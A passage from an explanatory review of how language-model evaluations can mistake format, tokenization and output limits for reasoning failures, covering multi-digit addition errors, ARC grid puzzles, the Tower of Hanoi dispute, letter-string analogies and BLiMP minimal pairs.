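- In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slipped sideways. The correct total of 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the second number slips one place to the right, the total becomes 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum.
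- In a *close carry error*, the model gets a borderline carry wrong. In 32 + 47 the units add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry, and a model that carries anyway writes 89 instead of 79. In 33 + 47 the units add up to 10, and a model that forgets to carry writes 70 instead of 80.

These two types cover more than half of every model's errors:

| Model | Errors that are misalignments or close carries | Digits per token |
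|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the remaining errors were answers at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one, sometimes running to thousands of digits.

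The misalignments show the influence of the tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned digits by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in each case is the width of a full token. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. At other lengths, each number ends in a token of only one or two digits, and Bie and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 is more likely to make mistakes with these shorter tokens. Uneven splitting of the two numbers can't explain the difference, because numbers of equal length split at the same places.

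However, the models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall, so multi-digit tokens are not the only cause. Longer tokens may even help a model align the digits, because it has fewer tokens to match up.

### Small error rates in long sums

For close carries, Bie and colleagues proposed a simple formula. Suppose a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. If a sum has n borderline columns, the probability of a correct answer is

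(1 − p)^n

Around a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a five-digit sum typically has one. If p is 0.02, the model would get that sum right 98% of the time. A 50-digit sum has roughly ten borderline columns, so n is 10 and the probability falls to 0.98^10, or about 82%. It is 67% at 100 digits, with 20 borderline columns, and about 2% at 1,000 digits, with 200.

Under the formula, accuracy falls as sums get longer even if the model slips at the same rate in every column. A graph of this decline therefore doesn't establish that the model understands short sums but not long ones. A clerk who knows the school method perfectly but makes a slip in one borderline column in 50 would produce the same curve.

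Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They fitted p to each model's overall error rate and looked at where the first carry error occurred. These positions were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, so the formula is an approximation.

### How models add

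In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) looked inside models to see whether they use the school method. They studied mainly Llama models that gave the whole answer in one token. According to Bie and colleagues' summary, a problem triggers several independent mechanisms, each flawed, that together favour the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For instance, one heuristic might favour answers between 150 and 180, and another might favour answers that end in 5.

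Other research has found that models represent numbers with *periodic features*, internal quantities that repeat at regular intervals as a number increases. A feature with a period of 10 works like the hand of a ten-hour clock, which points the same way for 7, 17 and 27. Each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 7 + 8. The hand also points the same way for 15 and 25, so the model needs information about a number's size as well. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes work by Kantamneni and Tegmark in which the two kinds of information together form a helix, a spiral that circles and rises as numbers increase. To add a and b, the models in that work turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b.

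Bolton and colleagues found a possible trace of periodic features in multiplication errors. When the small model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The model seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such effect, so it may be specific to the Qwen family.

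In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing its internal activity as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while a parallel path worked out its last digit. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, however, its output described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, an explanation it had presumably learned from text written by people. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's explanation of how it adds.

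A rough estimate of size is enough for 36 + 59, but in longer sums it can fail at the carries. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it does not work out carries as whole numbers. For each column it estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the correct carry. In 44444 + 55555, the carry potential Φ for the leftmost column is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0009 = 0.9999, so there is no carry. In 44445 + 55555, the last term becomes 0.0010 and Φ is exactly 1, so the model has to carry 1. A model with a slightly noisy estimate of Φ will easily confuse the two cases.

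Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. Bie and colleagues' close carries fit the same explanation, because a column that adds up to 9 or 10 puts Φ near 1. This is good evidence against the idea that the models simply follow the school method carelessly. Someone who forgets to carry should do so roughly as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10, but the models' errors were much more common in borderline cases.

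It is unclear how far the account extends beyond addition. When Bolton and colleagues applied it to multiplication, it fitted the errors worse than a flat line. It is also hard to show that a model uses the carry information it contains. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. But when Dalton replaced parts of that activity to switch a carry on or off, the answer changed as predicted in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs.

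A model's success also depends on how often the numbers in a problem appeared in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested models whose training text is public and counted how often the numbers in each question appeared in it. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. The rules of arithmetic don't depend on how common a number is, so a large gap suggests that the models relied partly on familiarity. Ni (2026) points out in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that training text is full of small integers, round numbers and common dates. A test made up of such numbers will overstate how well a model does arithmetic.

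### Poor conditions or no reliable procedure

Bie and colleagues conclude that models "are not finding reliable implementations for addition". One could object that the test conditions were poor. Few people could add two 50-digit numbers in their heads and recite the answer starting with the leftmost digit, but nobody would conclude that they can't add. On this view, the models fail because of awkward tokens and a prompt that discourages working out the steps and leaves most of them without a calculator.

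A model can score much higher when it writes out its working. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,000 problems that combined up to five simple operations on small numbers. It got 27.5% right when they asked for only the final answer and 97.2% when they asked for each intermediate result. It could do 99.6% of the individual calculations on their own, so a tester who saw only the 27.5% would have greatly underestimated its arithmetic.

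Writing out the working doesn't always help so much. Dalton gave Olmo-3-7B sums of two, four and six digits. On problems where it finished both kinds of reply, the fully trained version scored 86.9% with the answer alone and 93.1% with working. In Ni's tests on 44 number tasks, a high thinking setting raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 from 63.4% to 85.0% on inputs longer than the usual range, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on ordinary ones. These results are harder to compare with Bie and colleagues' because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can do hidden reasoning before they reply, even when the prompt asks for just the answer, and Bie and colleagues don't report the settings they used.

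A model that writes out its working also has to finish it. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) asked the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to add 20-digit numbers step by step. It got none of 20 sums right, and in 19 cases it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without giving an answer.

Changing the format doesn't always help either. Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of each number, which should make the columns easier to find, but accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.3%. When the model instead wrote its answer starting with the units digit, which removes the need to anticipate carries, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Each condition used different sums, so the size of these drops is uncertain, but they show that a format that is easier in principle can be harder for a model that has rarely seen it. Ni notes that reversed numbers work very well for models that learn addition that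 way from the start.

Results from late 2026 weaken the claim that models lack a reliable procedure, at least for the best models. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, where they got 37, 36 and 27 right. The shorter sums, which all three got right, included lengths at which Bie and colleagues had found frequent errors in 2025 models.

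The formula for close carries predicts about 5,200 borderline columns in the 40 longest sums. If all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were carry errors, it got about one borderline column in 1,700 wrong, compared with one in 50 in the example above. That is reliable by most human standards, though not by a calculator's. The three wrong answers were complete, had the same form as the correct ones and were well within the token limit, so nothing in them showed that they were wrong.

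Five weaker open-weight models got between 149 and 199 problems right, and mostly failed because they ran out of tokens on long ones. The very small Qwen3.5-0.8B got 23 right without showing its working and only 3 when it showed it.

A model may lack an addition procedure even though its architecture could hold one. Rivadeneira Quintero had an AI agent write an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small models, without training them on examples. In all ten attempts, the resulting model got every test sum of up to 30 digits right, although the agent had been able to run it only on sums of up to 12 digits. Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to do one small step at a time, such as adding two digits and a carry, while an ordinary program handled the two demands that cause trouble in a plain sum, finding the columns and working through them in the right order. Together they got all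 220 problems right. But the model also needed training in the steps themselves, because before training it could do only 12 of the 2,446 steps it would ever need.

A perfect score still doesn't prove that a model has a correct procedure. Barman and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both ordinary addition and "quus", an operation that gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No finite list of correct answers can rule out every such alternative.

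Rivadeneira Quintero's models got all 3,000 test sums right in every attempt, yet each can fail on a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that all add up to 9. In random sums, one column in ten adds up to 9, so the chance that a run of five begins at any given column is about 1 in 100,000. A test of 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits would probably not include such a run.

Each step depends only on the three cells of the sheet that the model sees. There are finitely many such views, so Mohsenvand checked all of them, not only a sample of sums, and proved that correct steps guarantee correct answers at any length, as long as the surrounding program is also correct. The proof doesn't extend to a model that writes out its working in the ordinary way, because each step can then depend on everything the model has written so far.

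### Checks on an addition test

A tester can find out what lies behind a low score by giving the same sums in several conditions. The scores in this table are invented:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, plain digits | 60% | 60% |
| Answer only, digits regrouped with commas | 94% | 61% |
| Working allowed | 97% | 66% |
| Calculator allowed | 100% | 99% |

The two models score the same on the ordinary test. Model A can add, and most of its errors come from the way the tokenizer groups the digits. Model B is unreliable at addition even in better conditions, although its score with a calculator shows that it understands the question and can copy a long number.

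When testing commas, it helps to try a second separator in the same positions, as *Tokenization counts* did, and also separators that leave the grouping unchanged. If every separator lowers the score, as the vertical bars did for Olmo-3-7B, the model may just be unused to the notation.

When a test allows written working, the tester should set a generous token limit and count unfinished replies separately, since a model that runs out of tokens hasn't necessarily added wrongly. When working is not allowed, the tester should check that the model did none. In a September 2026 post about reasoning without written steps, Subramani told GPT-6 Astra to begin its reply with the answer and confirmed from OpenAI's usage data that it had used no reasoning tokens. Even then, a low score may understate what a model can do. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward,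 Gould and Woodruff warn that models that normally reason at length may be unfamiliar with having to answer briefly.

Scores with and without a calculator measure different things, so evaluators should report them separately. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution made few errors, and those came from not using the tool or from copying its result incorrectly. The score with the tool may be more useful to someone choosing a model to handle invoices.

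A short program can sort the wrong answers by comparing each one with the shifted sums and looking for borderline carries. Many misalignments point to a problem with format or keeping track of position, while frequent errors at borderline carries suggest an approximate method of adding. Random sums contain few long runs of 9s, so the tester should deliberately include a variety of them. In Dalton's test, the sums with the longest chains of carries were among the easiest, with at least 96.8% correct, while sums that only looked as though they would produce a long chain were the hardest, at 65.6% to 73.8%.

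The number of sums tested at each length matters too. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it gets 100 out of 100 right, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

The answer key also needs checking. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online comparison, reported in May 2025 that no model had solved its hardest problem, a nine-digit multiplication. A June 2026 update corrected the expected answer, which JavaScript had rounded. Until then, a model that gave the exact product could have been marked wrong. After the correction, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right.

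## Separating reasoning from format in puzzles and grids

The addition tests in the previous section kept each sum the same and changed the conditions, for example by adding commas or allowing written working. A tester can do the same with puzzles by keeping the problem and its correct answer fixed, changing how the model receives the problem or has to reply, and comparing the scores. If the score rises sharply, the original format was probably hiding some of the model's ability. If it barely changes, the difficulty more likely lies elsewhere, although a different format might still raise the score.

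A change of format must not give away part of the solution. Printing a crossword in larger type helps someone with poor eyesight without answering any of the clues. Filling in a few letters would help almost anyone, so the tester would learn nothing about eyesight from a better score.

### A puzzle as a picture and as rows of numbers

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI developers often cite ARC scores as evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge.

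A tester can show the grids as pictures or write them as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. Suppose 0 is black and 3 is green. An invented puzzle might include this pair:

- Before: [[0,0,0,0,0], [0,3,0,0,0], [0,3,0,0,0], [0,3,3,0,0], [0,0,0,0,0]]
- After: [[0,0,0,0,0], [0,0,0,3,0], [0,0,0,3,0], [0,0,3,3,0], [0,0,0,0,0]]

As a picture, the first grid is a green L on a black background and the second is its mirror image, which most people would see immediately. The L is much harder to find in the numbers because its upright stroke is no longer a line, and each 3 in it comes five places after the one above. ARC grids can be 30 cells wide, so two cells that touch in the picture can be 30 places apart in the text.

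People usually see ARC puzzles as pictures and find them easy. Models have done poorly on them, and many researchers have concluded that the models reason poorly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They pointed out that people also struggle when the puzzles are given as numbers, and proposed that models given pictures fail mainly because they misperceive them.

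### Describing each picture before solving the puzzle

Wang and colleagues tested their idea by splitting the task into two stages. First, a model that handles both images and text describes each picture in words, focusing on features people notice easily, such as objects, colours and shapes. Then a model solves the puzzle using both the descriptions and the original pictures. The researchers compared the results with those of the same model working from the pictures alone.

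The model describes each picture separately to keep the rule out of its descriptions. If it saw the two grids above side by side, it might write that the L had been flipped, which is the rule. With only one grid in view, it can report a green L and its position, but it can't compare the grids until the second stage.

The experiment used three datasets. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two sets of drawings, one sharing a concept that the other lacks, and decides which set a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, some combinations of objects make a board light up, and the solver predicts what a new combination will do.

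| Dataset | Model | Pictures alone | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

Descriptions raised every score by 11 to 12.5 points. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o's score was two and a half times as high with descriptions, but it still failed four out of five puzzles.

Better perception may not account for the whole gain. The descriptions also give the model more text to work from, and writing out steps can raise scores even on problems without pictures. A second experiment on ACRE largely avoids this objection. LLaVA-1.5, the weaker model, still solved the puzzles, but GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. The score rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, close to GPT-4o's own 93%. LLaVA-1.5 had descriptions both times, so the gain must have come from what they contained. Most of the difference between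 the two models on ACRE therefore seems to come from how well they perceive the pictures.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 50 or 100 puzzles from each dataset and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They attributed about 80% of failures to perception. Better perception might fix a smaller share than that, because a model that misreads a picture might still reason badly after reading it correctly. Across the three datasets, adding descriptions cut perception errors from 103 to 62, but reasoning errors rose from 17 to 34. The net effect was that, of the 41 perception errors that disappeared, 24 became correct answers and 17 became reasoning errors. The models were already fairly old at the time, so the proportions may be different for current ones.

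### When pictures lower the score

According to *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025), earlier work on ARC gave models rows of numbers rather than pictures, so misread pictures can't explain the low scores in that work. When Zhang and colleagues simply replaced the numbers with pictures, the models did worse.

To find out why, they separated finding the rule from applying it. First they had each model study the examples as either numbers or pictures, write down the rule, and then apply it using numbers. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42.5% of the puzzles when it had found the rule from numbers and 45.5% when it had found it from pictures. Next they kept the rules found from pictures and changed only the format in which the model applied them. With numbers, o4-mini again scored 45.5%, but with pictures it scored 25.0%. GPT-4o's scores were lower but showed the same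 pattern. Using pictures to find the rule raised its score from 10.5% to 13.5%, while using them to apply the rule lowered its score from 13.5% to 6.25%.

A picture shows a shape as a whole, which helps a model detect that the shape has rotated or flipped. But in a picture of a 20-by-20 grid, models often confuse a cell with its neighbours, while a grid written as numbers gives the exact value of every cell. A model can identify the rule and still produce a wrong grid. Zhang and colleagues used pictures to find the rule and check the answer, and numbers to write the answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ARC by as much as 7.25 points over numbers alone.

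The choice of format therefore affects the score. Testers who can run both formats will learn more from the difference between the two scores than from either score alone. If there is time for only one, they should at least report which one they used.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 successor to ARC, replaces the fixed puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score on each level depends on how many actions the player takes, and a player that takes twice as many as people do earns a quarter of the credit.

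In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that perception is the main obstacle here too. In October 2026, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in four formats. People need about 10 actions to complete the level.

| What the model had | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
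| The same, and the ability to run Python code | 6 |

Banwait ran each format only once, on a single level, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the results would vary between attempts. It is also unclear why a single attempt yields a range of actions. The gap between the results with numbers and with the picture is still large enough to justify a test with many levels and repeated trials.

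In a second comparison, on a harder level, the model used up all its actions with only screenshots but finished in 6 actions when Banwait added a briefing. The briefing explained what the objects were for and how the game worked, which a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find out. Wang and colleagues took care to keep the rule out of their descriptions, but Banwait's briefing supplied much of it, so the improvement could reflect help with reasoning as much as with perception.

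Banwait also ran a complete agent, built on an open model, on all 25 public games. It scored 59.4% without automatic scene descriptions and 63.5% with them, again in one run each. This gain of about four points is much smaller than expected from the single-level test. In both runs the agent could write code to analyse the grid, which may have left less for the descriptions to add. The section on independent validation covers scores on the hidden games and the near-perfect scores that some developers report for themselves on the public ones.

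In the run without descriptions, 72% of the lost points came from levels that the agent never finished. Banwait attributes these failures to misperception, but defines it to cover any wrong belief about what an object "is or does". Learning what a switch does by stepping on it is closer to reasoning from evidence than to seeing, so a narrower definition would probably attribute a smaller share of the lost points to misperception.

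### Whether perception belongs in the test

One could reply to all these studies that perception is part of what ARC tests. Banwait describes ARC-AGI-3 as grounded in *core knowledge*, psychologists' term for people's basic grasp of things like objects and space. If the purpose is to measure how well a solver finds and uses the structure of an unfamiliar scene, a model that can't find the L has failed at the ability being tested, and describing the pictures in words would do part of the task for it.

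This is a good defence of ARC as a measure of the combined ability. It does not support the more common claim that a low score shows poor reasoning, because a model that reasons well can still score low if it misreads the grids. The defence is also weaker when people get pictures and models get numbers, because people then have much less work to do to find the objects, even though the rule is the same.

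### The Tower of Hanoi

The form of the answer can matter as much as the form of the question. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles they could lengthen without changing the rules. The Apple paper received wide press coverage, mostly for its Tower of Hanoi results.

In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one first moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

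M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Three disks need 7 moves, 8 disks need 255 and 15 disks need 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. These two could use up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move in the answer. Accuracy was high for small stacks, began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and then fell to zero. Near that point the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models could not reason in a general way beyond a certain complexity.

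The models did even worse on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes only 11 crossings, but most models already failed at this size.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and small errors

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the design of the experiments had caused the collapse. One objection was that some full answers would not fit within the token limit. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a full list for 15 disks would need around 328,000, five times the limit. Even 13 disks would exceed it, at about 82,000.

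Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before that. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen attributed these early failures to the models cutting long answers short on their own, and cited an output that broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

The objection to River Crossing was stronger. The experiments included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, so the models could only score zero. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that the main finding still held because the models had failed with three pairs, a case that does have a solution.

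There was also a dispute about whether chance caused the collapse. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a longer answer gives more opportunities for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. It still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9, so unlucky picks are not the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so the rerun does not rule out a small, steady rate of error.

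Such an error rate could cause much of the collapse, because errors compound over many moves as they do with borderline carries in long sums. With normal sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. A model that gets one move in 150 wrong, independently of the others, would solve about the same share, because (149/150)^255 is 0.18. It would solve 43% of 7-disk puzzles, 3% of 9-disk puzzles and 0.1% of 10-disk puzzles.

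One result doesn't fit a steady error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves of the 10-disk puzzle before its first error, but fewer than 50 of the 12-disk puzzle. The shortest solutions to both begin with the same 1,023 moves, so the start of the larger puzzle is no harder to carry out. The puzzle size given in the prompt seems to have affected the model's approach. That would fit Lawsen's suggestion that models take shortcuts when the answer would be very long, although there could be other causes.

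### Writing a program and carrying it out

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 mostly succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise success rates. Lawsen treats this as proof that the models' reasoning was intact.

Writing the program is a different task from listing the moves. The program can be a few lines long because it only has to state the method once, which is to move the smaller disks away, move the largest, and move the smaller ones back. The computer that runs it makes all 32,767 moves and keeps track of every disk, whereas a model that lists the moves has to track the disks itself. The program is also a standard exercise that probably appears many times in training data, so a model may write it from memory.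 Shojaee and colleagues gave this as a reason for not allowing tools in their tests.

The programs are good evidence that models know how to solve the puzzle, but no evidence that they can reliably follow a known method for hundreds of steps. The best evidence that they can't is that they failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the method.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached, so no single reply had to be long. They ran ten trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. This is strong evidence that reply length was not the main problem, at least for this model. The steady error rate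 could still be the cause, since a mistake in any of the short replies could spoil the whole attempt.

They also had two copies of the model take turns, which made performance worse. Difficulties began at 4 disks. In most trials, the copies kept making legal moves but looped without reaching the goal.

On River Crossing, the same researchers tested only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because each actor can stay with their own agent throughout. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the routine repeats until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. The model did much worse on 4 or 5 pairs with a boat for three, although those solutions are far shorter.

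In the 100-pair test, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a long and correct list of moves when the routine was simple. Its failures on the Tower of Hanoi therefore probably had more to do with keeping track of the disks than with the length of the list. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 add numbers hundreds of digits long with few errors, so they may well handle larger stacks too.

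### Letter strings and hidden counting

A task can also contain a step so easy for people that the tester overlooks it. *Letter-string analogies* are an example. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

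Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting material from its training data. They gave it the same kind of problem with a reordered alphabet. If the alphabet begins *x y l k w*, for example, the letter after *l* is *k*. Someone who understands the analogy should be able to use the new order, but memorised strings from the ordinary alphabet don't help. GPT-3 did worse on these problems than on those with the ordinary alphabet.

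Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with three GPT models and more than 250 people. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75% overall. The models' scores fell as the alphabets became less familiar, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 averaged 49% and 45%. On harder problems, such as those that also reversed the letters' order, people did badly too, and the contrast was weaker.

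In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that applying the rule to a made-up alphabet also requires a model to work out where each letter comes in an unfamiliar list, and that language models of the time were poor at counting. They gave GPT-4 a tool for running code, which it used mainly to look up letter positions. It then got 67% of the problems right when the rule involved neighbouring letters and 50% when it involved letters two places apart, and its overall performance did not differ significantly from people's. Without the tool, it did significantly worse than people.

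Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use this dispute to illustrate *auxiliary oversight*, their term for assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. People and models both have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but people can glance back at it on the screen. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this difference could explain the gap in scores even if the models understood the analogies.

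Lewis and Mitchell had checked for something similar by asking the models for the letter before or after a given one in each made-up alphabet. The models usually answered correctly, which makes it harder to blame the failures on the unfamiliar order alone. But finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several positions while working out a rule, so the models could still have had trouble counting within the full problem.

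Webb and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because they changed two conditions at once. Without code, they told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, it could also write out its reasoning at length, which may account for some or all of the improvement. A cleaner test would be to print a number next to each letter of the made-up alphabet and leave everything else the same. The numbers would be a hint that position matters, so human participants should get them too.

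The results of another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests are hard to explain by counting. The test used small grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-4 filled the gap correctly 81% of the time when it was always at the bottom right, but only 48% of the time when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77% on the same two versions. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in all nine cases, so it had not misunderstood the layout. This supports Lewis and Mitchell's view that its reasoning was fragile. Moving the gap may still add a hidden demand, since a language model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, as it does in training. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score, so unfamiliar symbols were not the problem in these grids.

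A made-up alphabet is no longer a barrier for the best newer models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each. For comparison, they quote a human score from Webb and colleagues' study, but only for letters two places apart.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
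| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People | – | 51.5% |

The amount of reasoning affected the scores. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the problems with neighbouring letters. All the problems used a single alphabet from a published benchmark, so the models may have seen it in training, and scores might be lower with a new alphabet.

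The weaker models' scores may also understate what they can do, because some problems have more than one reasonable answer. If *a d c b e* becomes *a b c d e*, the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. Applied to *p o n q r*, sorting gives *n o p q r* and swapping gives *p q n o r*, but the answer key accepts only the first. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors with code followed a valid alternative rule. These included all ten of GPT-4's errors on problems about repairing a sequence with letters two places apart. On the same type of problem, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. Long and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the key, so we can't tell from their scores how many of these failures followed another reasonable rule.

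## Testing language directly

To test a claim about language, the tester can choose a task that is hard because of the language itself. The simplest tests cover only the grammar of a language the model was trained on extensively. Others add a context, a new word or an unfamiliar language, and each addition makes the score depend more on reasoning.

### Pairs of sentences

A *minimal pair* consists of two sentences that differ in one small way, which makes one grammatical and the other not:

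- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

The tester multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn to get the probability of the whole sentence, rather than asking the model a question. As in the grammar tests on OLMo 2 described earlier, the model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Suppose the two sentences are "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". After "The cats", a model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.002 and "annoys" 0.0001, and it then gives "Tim" the same probability in both sentences. The grammatical sentence is 20 times as probable, so the model passes. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

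The pair about Tim comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs in English. There are 1,000 pairs of each of 67 types, and the types are grouped into 12 areas of grammar, such as agreement, the use of words like "ever", and forming questions. Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them in from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. To check the pairs, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge a sample of each type. The majority chose the intended sentence 96.4% of the time, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time.

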